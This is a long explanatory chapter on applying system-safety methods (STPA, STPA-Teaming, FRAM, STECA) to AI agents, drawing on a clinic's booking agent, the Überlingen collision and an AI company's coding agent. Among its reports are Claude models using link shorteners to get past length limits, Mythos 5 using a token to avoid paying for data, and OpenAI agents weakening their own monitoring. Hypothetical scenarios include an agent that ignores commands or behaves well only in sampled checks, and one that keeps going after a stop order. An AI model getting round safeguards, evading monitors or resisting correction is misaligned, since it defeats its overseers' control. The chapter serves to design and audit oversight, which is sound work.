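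Limits enforced by software act before the harm occurs and as fast as the agent does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden ones, which looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But a limit covers only what its designers foresaw or what a classifier can recognise. Willison thinks Anthropic's "auto mode", in which software does most of the approving, is better than constantly asking the user, but points out that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. Agents also find ways around limits. Search Engine Journal reports that several Claude models used free link-shortening services to get past length limits that Anthropic had set partly to block attacks. A limit can also block a correct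 command, as the aircraft on the wet runway showed, so somebody needs the right to override it, and the map should include that person.

If nobody can tell which runs are dangerous, the remaining option is to limit them all. Anthropic did this in October 2026, when it extended an earlier cutoff of live internet access to all its internal evaluations. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to The Tribune. A broad stop is quick to decide on because it needs no diagnosis. Anthropic could do this because its evaluations can wait, whereas a medical practice that cut off its agent at two in the afternoon would have patients waiting. The cutoff would not have covered at least one of the cases Anthropic reported, in which Mythos 5 used a token to avoid paying for public data, because it arose while a researcher was using the model for ordinary work.

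How the practice controls an action should depend on the kind of action. The server can refuse any change that moves a wound check past the surgeon's date, unless a doctor overrides it. Texts cannot be unsent, so a person should approve them before they go out, in batches small enough to read. The receptionist can let routine moves within the same day go ahead and correct any mistakes before the affected patients leave home.

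## Shared, overlapping and changing control

With those limits in place, four controllers can affect whether a wound check moves. The agent proposes the change, the server can refuse it, a doctor can overrule the server, and the receptionist may be able to edit the book herself. Each of these powers has a good reason, but they can interfere with one another. For instance, the receptionist might move a visit by hand while the agent is planning a batch from a minute-old copy of the book.

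### Four arrangements

Leveson and Thomas draw four ways of connecting controllers to what they control. The practice could use any of them.

| Arrangement | At the practice | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel controllers | The receptionist and the agent both edit the book, and neither directs the other | Each can act at once | Each may assume the other is handling a problem |
| A chain | The receptionist directs the agent, and only the agent edits the book | It is clear who does what | Slower reactions, and the receptionist depends on the agent |
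| A chain with a bypass | The same, but the receptionist can also edit the book herself | A way round a faulty agent | The agent may not know that she has used it |
| Many controllers, many processes | The manager sets the batch size, doctors protect visits, and the agent changes the book and sends texts | Each controller handles what it knows best | A controller may see only indirect effects, and perhaps nobody sees the whole |

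Leveson and Thomas suggest the parallel arrangement for emergencies, when several operators should each be able to abort an operation without going through a chain of command. Two people can easily get in each other's way when both start something, but rarely when both press Stop. A practice could therefore let anyone stop the agent but give only one person at a time the right to start a batch.

In one of their cases, parallel commands killed a maintenance worker on a military aircraft. He had switched on a mechanical lock to keep the bomb bay door from closing while he was in its path. People in the cockpit gave the command to close the door. The lock held, but the command stayed in force, so the door closed on him when he released the lock several hours later.

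Software that queues commands can do something similar. If a doctor approves a batch at nine and a fault delays it until noon, the agent will carry out a decision that may no longer make sense. An approval should expire after a set time, and the server should check the book again before it acts.

### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened.

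The aircraft were on crossing routes at 36,000 feet, and a single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague was resting, a night-time habit that managers had tolerated for years. The controller on duty was working at two screens set to different scales and was also guiding a delayed Airbus to another airport. Maintenance work had cut the main telephone lines and, without his knowledge, disabled the visual conflict alert on his screens. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him.

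Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When two equipped aircraft are about to collide, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew obeys. The Tupolev crew has just begun its descent and continues |
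| 33 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller, who has had no acknowledgement, repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent". A call from the Airbus overlaps the report, and the controller does not notice it |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
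| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but BFU concludes that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS is designed to separate two aircraft when both crews follow its advisories. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

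The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports the investigators' conclusion that both crews were following the procedures they had learned. The Boeing operator's training followed a clear American circular that told pilots to respond to an advisory immediately. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument, although the operator's procedures prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. International rules left pilots to use their best judgement and did not cover an advisory that conflicted with a controller's instruction. European guidance from 1998 gave TCAS priority in that case but was not legally binding on either aircraft.

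A control map would have shown the conflict as two downward lines to the flight crew, one from TCAS and one from the air traffic controller, with no line connecting TCAS and the controller. If the analyst treats TCAS as an instrument that only informs, as the Tupolev's manual in effect did, its line becomes a sideways arrow and the map no longer shows the conflict. Leveson and Thomas note that pilots are required to follow TCAS advisories, so in some respects TCAS controls the pilots, even though pilots can also adjust its settings.

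The map would also lack an upward line from TCAS to the air traffic controller. The equipment included an automatic link for reporting advisories to the ground, but it was not yet in use, so the controller relied on a crew finding time to radio him.

This map could have been drawn before the flight, because the published rules and the equipment already showed the two downward lines and the missing upward one. It would not have settled which instruction took priority, because that was for the authorities to decide. In October 2002, BFU recommended that the international rules require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whatever air traffic control says, and in 2004 it recommended developing the automatic link. A map would also not have made up for the staffing. With a working visual alert, the controller would have had time to keep the aircraft well apart, and TCAS would not have reacted.

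### STPA-Teaming

The controller's instruction and the TCAS advisory were dangerous only in combination, so an analyst who examines one control action at a time could judge both safe. STPA-Teaming, which Andrew Kopeikin developed at MIT under Leveson's supervision, extends STPA to look for dangerous combinations of control actions.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes the structure of any group of controllers along seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to Überlingen.

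| Dimension | Range | At Überlingen |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | People, machines or both | Both |
| Hierarchy | Supervisor and supervised, peers, or a mix | The air traffic controller above two crews who were peers |
| Intent | Cooperative, adversarial or mixed | Cooperative |
| Connectivity | Everyone linked, some linked, or disconnected | TCAS linked the aircraft to each other but not to Zurich |
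| Information exchange | Messages, observation, or only prediction | Radio messages and radar |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, changing or improvised | Prescribed, but differently for each crew |
| Origins | Designed together, or meeting in the field | The TCAS units were designed to work together, but rules for using them alongside air traffic control were incomplete |

The framework also names nine dynamics, the ways in which controllers work together or change their relationship. In terms of the practice, they are roughly these:

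- Cognitive alignment: the receptionist and the agent have the same picture of the book.
- Lateral coordination: two receptionists agree who will ring whom, without asking the manager.
- Mutually closing control loops: the agent moves a visit, and the receptionist learns from the patient whether the new time works.
- Shared authority: both may move the same visit.
- Transfer of authority: the receptionist hands a half-finished batch to a doctor.
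- Dynamic authority: the agent may do more on quiet days than on busy ones.
- Dynamic hierarchy: a senior receptionist directs the desk until the manager arrives.
- Dynamic membership: a temporary agent joins for the vaccination season.
- Dynamic connectivity: the telephone system fails, and reception can no longer hear from patients.

Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions between controllers from the aerospace literature. In their sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than systems already in use, though they caution that the sample is not representative. Few systems with such complex interactions have entered service in aerospace, partly because engineers lack good ways to show that they are safe. By contrast, many companies that use AI agents already run them in teams.

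To find dangerous combinations of actions, the analyst lists them all and asks in which contexts each one leads to a hazard. Suppose the receptionist and the agent can each move a visit and each text the patient. Each of these four actions can be given or withheld, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. A second list covers timing, with eight possible orders for two actions, such as the agent starting to text before the receptionist has finished moving the visit. Three controllers with three actions each would produce 512 combinations of the first kind, so Kopeikin uses an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the work.

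The procedure looks for four kinds of trouble with authority:

| Problem | What could happen at the practice |
|---|---|
| Gap | The receptionist and the agent each leave the text to the other, and the patient comes at the old time |
| Overlap | Both text the patient, with different times |
| Transfer | The receptionist takes over a batch, but the agent makes one more change before it stops |
| Mismatch | The agent may move a visit, but the receptionist answers for the result |

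Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same team had missed. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and Kopeikin also developed the method. Analyzing almost any system a second time will turn up something new, so a fairer test would have separate teams analyze the same system for the same number of hours, some with the extension and some without.

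A related extension, STPA-Coordination, checks nine elements that coordination needs, among them authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a five-day Norwegian military course for drone operators. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles, one assigning the mission's tasks and the other handling launch, landing and batteries. They sometimes mistook a colleague's message for a command, or the reverse, especially while switching roles, and this delayed their work. The paper recommends training operators to tell messages from commands and giving them an interface that shows who has command authority. Its evidence comes mainly from observing two sessions, one of which strong gusts cut short, so it doesn't show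 how often the confusion happens.

### When one party acts and another answers

An authority-responsibility mismatch exists when one party is allowed to carry out an action but another is responsible for the result. Any delegation creates this mismatch, and the responsible party then has to monitor the party that acts.

Under the international procedures in force at the time of the Überlingen collision, once an aircraft left its clearance to follow a TCAS advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The Boeing began to descend on its advisory about five seconds before the controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. On a strict reading, he was no longer responsible for separating the two aircraft when he repeated the instruction, but he had no way of knowing this.

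Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh study function allocation, the division of work between people and automation. They simulate the same work under different divisions and compare the results, including mismatches between responsibility and authority. Simulation can show that a mismatch that looks minor on paper recurs hundreds of times a day or falls at the busiest moment.

The practice can make a rough version of this measurement from its log. The agent makes 120 changes a day and the receptionist answers for all of them, so there are 120 mismatched actions. If a doctor both decides and answers for the 12 visits that have a latest safe date, 108 remain. At half a minute for each side-by-side check, the receptionist needs 54 of her 60 spare minutes. If she had only 30, the practice could let the agent do less, or the manager could formally take responsibility for routine moves that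 follow the rules. If she stayed responsible for changes she had no time to check, the mismatch would remain without the monitoring.

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

An orchestrator and its sub-agents usually look like a simple chain of control, but sub-agents can unintentionally become parallel controllers. Suppose the practice replaces its agent with an orchestrator and three sub-agents: one reads referral letters, one changes the book and one sends texts. The booking agent stops responding for a minute, so the orchestrator starts a replacement. If the first agent was only slow, two agents are now editing the book. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar human error, in which people believe a machine has shut down when it has not. This has happened where people and robots share a workspace.

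The server could accept changes from only one booking agent at a time and cancel the first agent's access before letting the replacement in. This is a firmer remedy than telling the orchestrator to be careful, which would rely on its judgement.

The sub-agents may also have the drone operators' problem. If they exchange messages in ordinary language, a suggestion from the agent that reads letters can look much like an order from the orchestrator. The software that carries the messages should label each one with its sender and whether that sender may give orders. A label written by the agent itself proves little, because a forged letter could cause the agent to write a false one.

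Finally, the receptionist may want to instruct the booking agent without going through the orchestrator. The practice needs a rule that her instruction takes priority, and the orchestrator needs a message telling it what she changed. Otherwise, it may treat a visit she moved as an error and move it back.

### Handing over between agent and person

Under the international procedures in force at Überlingen, the controller could lose responsibility for an aircraft without knowing it, but he regained it only when he acknowledged the crew's report that the aircraft was back on its clearance or returning to it. The first hand-over needed no acknowledgement because nobody has time to wait for one when a collision is seconds away, so the controller could miss it.

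The Boeing's cockpit offers a model for non-urgent hand-overs. About a minute before the collision, the copilot handed control to the captain to go to the lavatory, and a second later the captain confirmed that he had taken over. At the practice, the agent could likewise keep control of a batch until a named person accepts it, and then stop making changes.

Whoever takes over also needs an up-to-date process model. Leveson and Thomas point out that TCAS's starting values are based on the aircraft being on the ground. Pilots can restart it in the air, where those values may be wrong. A receptionist who takes over after the agent's twentieth change is in a similar position if she knows only the plan she approved. She needs a list of the visits already moved, the texts already sent and the change in progress.

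A hand-over is harder still when the automation forces it. On Air France flight 447, a probe that measured airspeed iced over and the autopilot shut itself off. At the same time, the flight control software switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against stalling, so the pilots had to take over an aircraft that also behaved differently. An agent that passes work to a person whenever it can't work out what to do creates a milder version of this problem, because the person gets the hardest cases with the least preparation. The practice can reduce this by having the agent hand over early, for instance as soon as it finds two conflicting records, and by giving reception time to read them before anyone has to act.

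### One map for each mode

A single map can't show who is in control if that changes during the day. Leveson and Thomas use the term *supervisory mode* for who or what is controlling the automation at a given time, when more than one controller could do so. It is clearest to draw one map for each mode and mark the transitions between them. Each transition needs notes on what triggers it, who may trigger it, what happens to unfinished work, and how each controller learns of it.

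Two maps would have been enough for the two aircraft at Überlingen. In ordinary flight, the air traffic controller directs both crews. Once TCAS issues an advisory, it directs them, and the controller may only pass on information about other traffic. A note on the maps would have shown that the controller learns of the advisory by radio, when a crew has time to report it. That ought to have worried anyone who compared it with the 36 seconds available.

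The practice might need three maps:

| Mode | Who controls the book | Who can start it | How the others learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | The agent makes routine moves, and a doctor decides on protected visits | The manager | A label on every screen |
| Doctor absent | The agent proposes changes, and the receptionist approves them in small batches | The manager or the receptionist | The label changes, and the server lowers the agent's limits |
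| By hand | Reception only | Anyone at the desk | The server refuses the agent's changes and messages the manager |

Three modes allow six transitions, and the analyst should check each one that can happen in practice. Switching from "ordinary day" to "by hand" must cancel any queued texts. Only the manager can switch back to "ordinary day", and the agent must then reread the book before it changes anything. The server should hold the current mode, so that a receptionist and an agent working from different modes cannot both make changes.

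Some agents can change who controls what by starting new agents, assigning them tasks or changing permissions. These changes can happen within seconds, too fast for anyone to redraw the map each time. The analyst can instead map the most that the rules allow. One box might stand for "up to three sub-agents", with a note that each sub-agent may have only rights that the orchestrator already holds and loses them when its task ends. Software outside the agents has to enforce those limits, and a log should record every new agent and every change in rights.

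Changing who controls what is itself a control action, so it needs its own downward line on the map. If the orchestrator can edit the list of permissions, the line runs from the orchestrator to the list. If that list also sets the orchestrator's own limits, the lines form a circle, and the limits hold only as long as the orchestrator doesn't change them. To prevent this, the practice can let only the manager and the contractor change the orchestrator's entry, then test the restriction by having the orchestrator try to raise its own batch limit in a test copy.

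## Searching the map for unsafe control

The practice's maps show who can direct the appointment book in each mode, what they can see and what they can stop. In the last two steps of STPA, analysts search those maps for unsafe control actions and their causes.

### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

The analyst lists the control actions down the side of a table, puts the four ways an action can be unsafe across the top, and fills in the circumstances that would make each one dangerous. Mistiming includes acting in the wrong order. Two rows for the practice might look like this:

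| Control action | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist approves a batch | The doctor is ill and patients are about to set off | The batch moves a wound check past the surgeon's date | The patients have already left home | Does not apply |
| Doctor protects a visit | The surgeon has set a latest date for it | The only doctor who could see the patient is away | The agent has already moved the visit | Protection ends before the visit takes place |

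Approval is a single act with no duration, but protection of a visit lasts until someone lifts it. If the software had separate commands to protect and release a visit, neither command would have a duration, and releasing a visit too soon would count as a timing error. Leveson and Thomas point out that the analysis covers the problem either way.

A cell can hold several entries or none. Control actions that carry a quantity need extra thought, because the amount can be too large or too small, or the action can be in the wrong direction. If the practice manager caps batches at 400 changes, a batch can be too big for anyone to check, and if the cap is two, reception spends all afternoon approving batches. In the handbook's aircraft example, a brake command in the wrong direction brakes one side harder than the other and turns the plane.

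The same table covers people and software. For example, the flight crew can switch off the brake computer. That is unsafe if the computer is working normally and the crew needs its skid protection, but failing to switch it off is unsafe if the brakes are behaving abnormally.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, meaning that every unsafe control action fits one of them. An analyst can still miss unsafe actions when filling in the columns. For example, an analyst who doesn't know that some blood tests require fasting won't think to list moving a fasting patient's test from eight in the morning to four in the afternoon.

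### What a good entry contains

Each entry has five parts:

| Part | Aircraft example | Practice example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The automatic braking function | The receptionist |
| Type | gives | gives |
| Control action | the brake command | approval of a batch |
| Context | during a normal take-off | when the batch moves a wound check past the surgeon's date |
| Link to a hazard | The aircraft slows down after the point at which it can safely abandon take-off | A wound check stands in the book later than the surgeon ordered |

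An entry has to specify the context in which a control action is unsafe, because designers would leave out an action that was always dangerous. A common mistake is to give the result instead, as in "the receptionist approves a batch and a patient's wound becomes infected". Nobody could turn that into a rule for the software or for staff.

Another mistake is to put a belief into the context, as in "the receptionist approves a batch that she wrongly thinks is safe". The context should describe what is actually true. Her belief is one possible cause of the approval, and the analyst looks for causes in the next step. She might also approve a batch she knows is bad because a doctor told her to.

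An existing safeguard doesn't justify deleting an entry. Leveson and Thomas argue that the safeguard may fail when needed, and that the controller's behavior would be undesirable even if the safeguard worked. At the practice, the server can refuse a late wound check only if someone has typed the surgeon's date into the book. The drawback of assuming the worst is a long list that doesn't show which entries are most likely to matter.

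When an entry leads to none of the listed hazards, the list is often missing one. Suppose the receptionist could approve a batch that moves a deaf patient to a day without a sign-language interpreter. If no listed hazard covers this, the practice should add one.

The analyst can then rewrite each entry as a constraint on the controller, such as "the receptionist must not approve a batch that moves a wound check past the surgeon's date". The constraint also shows what the controller must be able to see, in this case the dates.

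### From an entry to its causes

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action, or the hazard it would cause, could come about. John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, has since proposed a stricter way to find these scenarios. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts them into four classes according to where in the loop the trouble starts. Applied to the receptionist's approval of a late wound check, they are:

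| Where the trouble starts | What the analyst supposes | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The screen shows the late date, but she approves the batch | After months of good batches, she has stopped reading the list |
| Feedback | The new date is too late, but the screen does not show it | The agent has the wound check on file as a routine review |
| Control path | She refuses the batch, but the agent receives an approval | A colleague approved the same batch at the other desk |
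| Controlled process | The agent receives no approval, but the visit moves | The agent's account can edit the book without one |

Each class needs a different remedy. Retraining the receptionist could help only with the first. The second needs better data, the third a rule about who may approve what, and the fourth a change to the agent's permissions.

Thomas illustrates the first class with the Mars Polar Lander. The analyst supposes that the touchdown sensors correctly indicate that the lander is in the air, and asks why the software would shut down the engines anyway. This probably happened at 40 metres, when the software acted on an old marker. The question leads to a requirement that the software must not cut the engines without a current landing signal. According to Thomas, the actual software lacked this requirement, and the safety assessment missed the omission because its methods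 look for failing parts. He was working back from a known accident, so the example explains the question well but can't show that a team would have found the flaw beforehand.

A scenario that attributes unsafe control to bad feedback is incomplete without the reason the feedback was bad. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, the brake computer does not brake after landing because its data wrongly indicate that the aircraft has already stopped. The wheel-speed reading can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working. An engineer can fix that problem, but could do little with "the computer had the wrong speed".

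Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure" or "delayed feedback", instead of writing scenarios. For the practice, such a list might contain "missing dates" and "hurried approval". A missing date does little harm if the receptionist rings every patient, and a hurried approval does little harm if the server checks the dates. The danger comes when both happen on the same afternoon. To cover deliberate attacks, the analyst also asks whether someone could forge, alter or block the command or the feedback.

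Working out every cause in detail would take a long time. Thomas advises starting with broad scenarios, looking for solutions to them, and adding detail only where it is needed. He reports that on real projects, specialists who knew the system could suggest causes for a broad scenario in under 15 minutes. The practice might decide early on to have the server check dates, then spend its time on how that check could go wrong.

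Thomas lists 14 applications, in fields from nuclear power to driver-assistance software, and reports that every one revealed critical scenarios people had overlooked. Several are theses from MIT, where he works, including Kopeikin's, so the doubts about Kopeikin's comparison apply here too. He also says the stricter process has more rules and takes longer to teach, and it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

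### Prompts for AI components

Most analysts can imagine a tired receptionist, but they may have little idea of how an AI agent could go wrong. In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues published a set of prompts to help with this. They took a simple loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and considered each part of the loop in turn. Their prompts are short descriptions of loss scenarios, which an analyst can use in the fourth step of STPA. Rephrased as questions, the main ones are:

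| Part of the loop | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| How people decide | Has anyone set limits for the AI, and do they still suit what it can do? Would people hesitate to switch it off because they depend on it? Have they relaxed a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong yet? Does the AI act faster than they can decide? |
| What people believe | Does the AI pursue the goal they intended, or one that looked the same in testing? Could it behave well in tests and differently in use? Is it more capable than they think, or less? Have conditions changed since they tested it? |
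| The AI system | Could it ignore a command because it thinks it has a better way to reach the goal? Does it pursue only some of its goals, or rank them differently from what people intended? Does it obey only when a command suits a goal of its own? |
| Commands and feedback | Could it treat a genuine command as coming from an impostor? Could it distort the information people use to check it? How long does a correction take to reach it? |

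Barrett and colleagues try the prompts on an invented case in which an intelligence agency has an agent read terrorism suspects' chats and flag any sign of a planned bombing. Supervisors check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats. In one scenario, they order the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain term. The agent does not comply because it works out that this would swamp the staff with false alarms. The supervisors notice the missing flags and force the change through, which makes staff more likely to miss a real threat. The supervisors' process model is wrong in this scenario, so a more obedient agent would make things worse.

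In another scenario, the agent can predict which chats the supervisors will sample and behaves well only in those. Even people who think such behaviour unlikely can guard against it with almost no effort by choosing the sample at random and preventing the agent from accessing the selection method.

A medical practice cannot find out whether its agent's underlying model has hidden goals, but it can ask what would limit the damage if the model did. A check on the server and restricted permissions would probably do so, and they also protect against ordinary mistakes. The prompts about dependence and relaxed safeguards are easier for a small organisation to use, because its staff can answer them.

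Barrett and colleagues cover only the simplest arrangement, leaving out systems with several interacting agents, AI systems that act as controllers or assist a human controller, and people who deliberately undermine control. They give little attention to the managers and regulators above the human controller, and consider systems only in operation, not during design, training or retirement. The prompts therefore suit the loop between the receptionist and the agent, but not the one in which the agent controls the appointment book, and they offer little help with an orchestrator and its sub-agents. Barrett and colleagues describe the list as preliminary and did not compare it with other methods.

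### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues ran a search of this kind in their June 2026 study of an AI developer whose engineers use an agent to write code. They chose this setting because such an agent may be able to change the company's infrastructure, and possibly the systems that train and evaluate the agent itself.

The researchers based this generic company on documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on Californian and EU law. They had no operational data, so the findings apply to a plausible company and are not evidence about any real one.

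They assumed that the company already had reasonable safeguards. It protects its model weights, monitors its agents automatically, has people review code before it enters the shared codebase, runs at least some agents in sandboxes (closed environments that limit what they can reach), and lets staff report worrying behaviour. They then asked what could still go wrong. The researchers define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition is closer to the safety-engineering sense of the phrase than most uses in AI are.

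The study used STECA to search the published documents, STPA to find unsafe control actions, and FRAM to find ways that working controls can gradually weaken. It ran the three methods in parallel but recommends using them in that order in future studies.

### Jobs without an owner

The roughly 50 gaps and inconsistencies that STECA found come from a model with 21 rows, each describing one control loop.

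The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement, so most of the findings in those areas are about whether review is fast enough and can handle the volume. For example, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. There may also be more new code than reviewers can check.

The documents contain much less about who is in charge of the rules. Four control actions have no named executor:

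- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may reach
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of the model, and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires risk assessments and summaries. It also requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Companies presumably have staff who do this work, but outsiders who don't know which role is responsible cannot check whether those staff have the information and authority they need.

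The documents have a similar gap on enforcement rules. They describe access controls, a list of commands the agent may run, automated tests for security-relevant code, and sandboxes, but not who writes the rules these mechanisms apply. This matters because code reviewers judge one change at a time, so they may approve many exceptions that are each reasonable but add up to a policy nobody would have approved as a whole.

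The third pattern concerns the authority to widen or narrow a model's use. An executive-level safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, and Carlucci and colleagues find no named controller with the matching authority to cut back its use. This seems slightly overstated, because their table also gives that officer scaling decisions, which can restrict how widely the company uses a model. But nobody named in the documents has the job of pausing or restricting a model that is already in use. The table lists no feedback for either of the officer's decisions, so it is unclear how the officer would learn that an early authorisation was a mistake.

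### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, the researchers used their main map, which has only three controllers, each with a few control actions:

| Controller | Control actions | An unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight team | Stop an agent; replace its output with a trusted model's | It stops the agent after the agent has produced harmful output |
| Software engineer | Stop an agent; instruct it by chat; change its permissions | The engineer leaves the agent with permissions that its task does not need |
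| Coding agent | Write code; run commands | It goes on writing code after the engineer has told it to stop |

The full table has 22 unsafe control actions. Carlucci and colleagues single out the oversight team's late stop and give two main reasons for it. The team may recognise the problem but take too long to get through the company's decision procedure, or a warning may exist but reach the team late or not at all. No part is broken in either case, and a better off switch would not help.

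They used Thomas's four classes to look for causes. A language model produced about 250 scenarios, and a second instance of it grouped them into 35 general types. Many of these apply to stopping an agent:

| Where the trouble starts | Number of types | Example for a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 10 | After many harmless alerts, the team no longer reacts to a real one |
| Feedback | 9 | The warning disappears among routine data from other agents |
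| Control path | 7 | The shutdown needs the agent's cooperation, and the agent is not responding |
| Controlled process | 9 | Automated systems have already picked up the harmful code |

Stopping a healthy agent can also do lasting damage, because people may then be slower to order or obey the next stop.

The researchers reviewed the language model's output, but they warn that using the model can skew which scenarios they considered and does not guarantee full coverage. They also acknowledge that a full analysis would identify more unsafe control actions. Some of these may belong in the empty cells of their table. For example, the table has no entry for replacing the agent's output too late, by which time an engineer may already have used the harmful version. It has an entry for an agent that writes code after the engineer has told it to stop, but none for an agent that runs a command after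 being told to stop.

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the risks because estimating likelihood and severity would require incident records that are not public. Singling out the late stop therefore does not mean it is the greatest danger. Leaving the risks unranked is sensible for outsiders, but the list is of limited use until someone inside a company sets priorities.

### How ordinary work wears controls down

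Analysts use STPA to look for control actions that would be unsafe. With the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, they assume that everyone is doing their job acceptably well and check whether normal variation in several jobs could combine into a bad outcome.

The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by up to six aspects: what starts it (input), what it produces (output), what must be true beforehand (precondition), what it uses up (resource), what regulates it (control) and its time limits (time). Two functions are connected if the output of one serves as an aspect of the other. The analyst then considers what would happen if several connected functions were at the weak end of their acceptable range at once.

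Carlucci and colleagues model four everyday functions. A developer gives the agent tasks and submits the results, the agent writes and runs code, automated checks and a human reviewer decide whether to accept the code, and a monitoring system examines the agent's sessions. Outside these functions, other teams provide the infrastructure and set the policies.

Two features of this model matter most. The policies shape all four everyday functions, so changing them affects all four at once. The monitoring happens after a session ends, so its risk score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code. The researchers derive four patterns from this model.

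The first is correlated drift. Exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, someone removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision makes sense, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken control. For example, if three independent checks each miss one bad change in ten, one bad change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check comes to miss three in ten, 27 in 1,000 get through, and if the checks also come to miss the same changes, as many as 300 could.

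Replacing the model causes a more sudden problem, because the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. The mismatch could be greatest if staff get the new model before the company has finished testing it or updating the monitors.

The third pattern develops over months, as code written by the agent becomes the baseline for judging the agent. The agent reads the existing codebase before each task and then adds to it, so more of the tests, documentation and examples of normal code come to reflect its judgement. If the agent has a systematic blind spot, the tests that should reveal it may develop the same one.

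Finally, the agent's explanation can anchor the reviewer, who receives it with the code and tends to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this affects careful reviewers too, so more time would not solve it. One possible remedy is for reviewers to write down what they think the code does before they read the explanation.

These patterns are plausible, but the study could not test whether they occur or how strong they are. FRAM models work as done, which requires direct observation, but the researchers had only public documents, which describe work as imagined. They also had to depart from the method's usual assumption that technology varies little, because an AI agent's output varies in much the same way as a person's. They discarded a pattern in which an agent leaks data through side effects of its work, because it was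 unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. They discarded another because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

FRAM also assumes good faith: that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to escape monitoring would break this assumption. None of the four patterns requires such an agent, but FRAM would not be a good way to look for one. Evasion can also be hard to identify. When OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring in October 2026, the company could not say whether the cause was an attempt at evasion or harmless over-persistence, and FRAM could accommodate only the second. STPA can include the problem in either case. One of the eight hazards in the June study is that the system under evaluation influences the tools that monitor it.

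### What companies should disclose

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that outsiders need two kinds of information. The first is which controls exist, who is responsible for each, and what feedback that person gets. A sufficiently detailed description of the company's control structure could provide this. Laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks help, but the frameworks still leave the gaps that the researchers found using STECA. Each requirement that they could not check against public evidence becomes a specific request for disclosure. Many of these requests should be easy to meet, since a company could answer them by naming a role.

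The second kind concerns whether the controls still work as conditions change, which no one-off document can establish. The researchers suggest that companies regularly report:

- how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers
- how long it takes to get from an alert to an intervention
- how much agent-written code there is for each reviewer, and how good a sample of the reviews is
- how many exceptions to permission and sandbox rules are in force, and how old they are

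AI regulation does not generally require such figures, and some of them could help an attacker. The researchers therefore propose two levels of disclosure. The public would see combined or redacted figures, while an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted firm, would get the full data in confidence. The auditor's access matters because a company that calculates its own figures is reporting on itself. For example, its average time from alert to intervention can look good if the monitoring misses the difficult cases.

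They also recommend that AI companies apply these methods to their own use of agents and check every finding against the controls they have in place. Only the companies have the records to confirm, for instance, whether reviewers accept an agent's explanation too readily.

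## A worked example: paying supplier invoices with two agents

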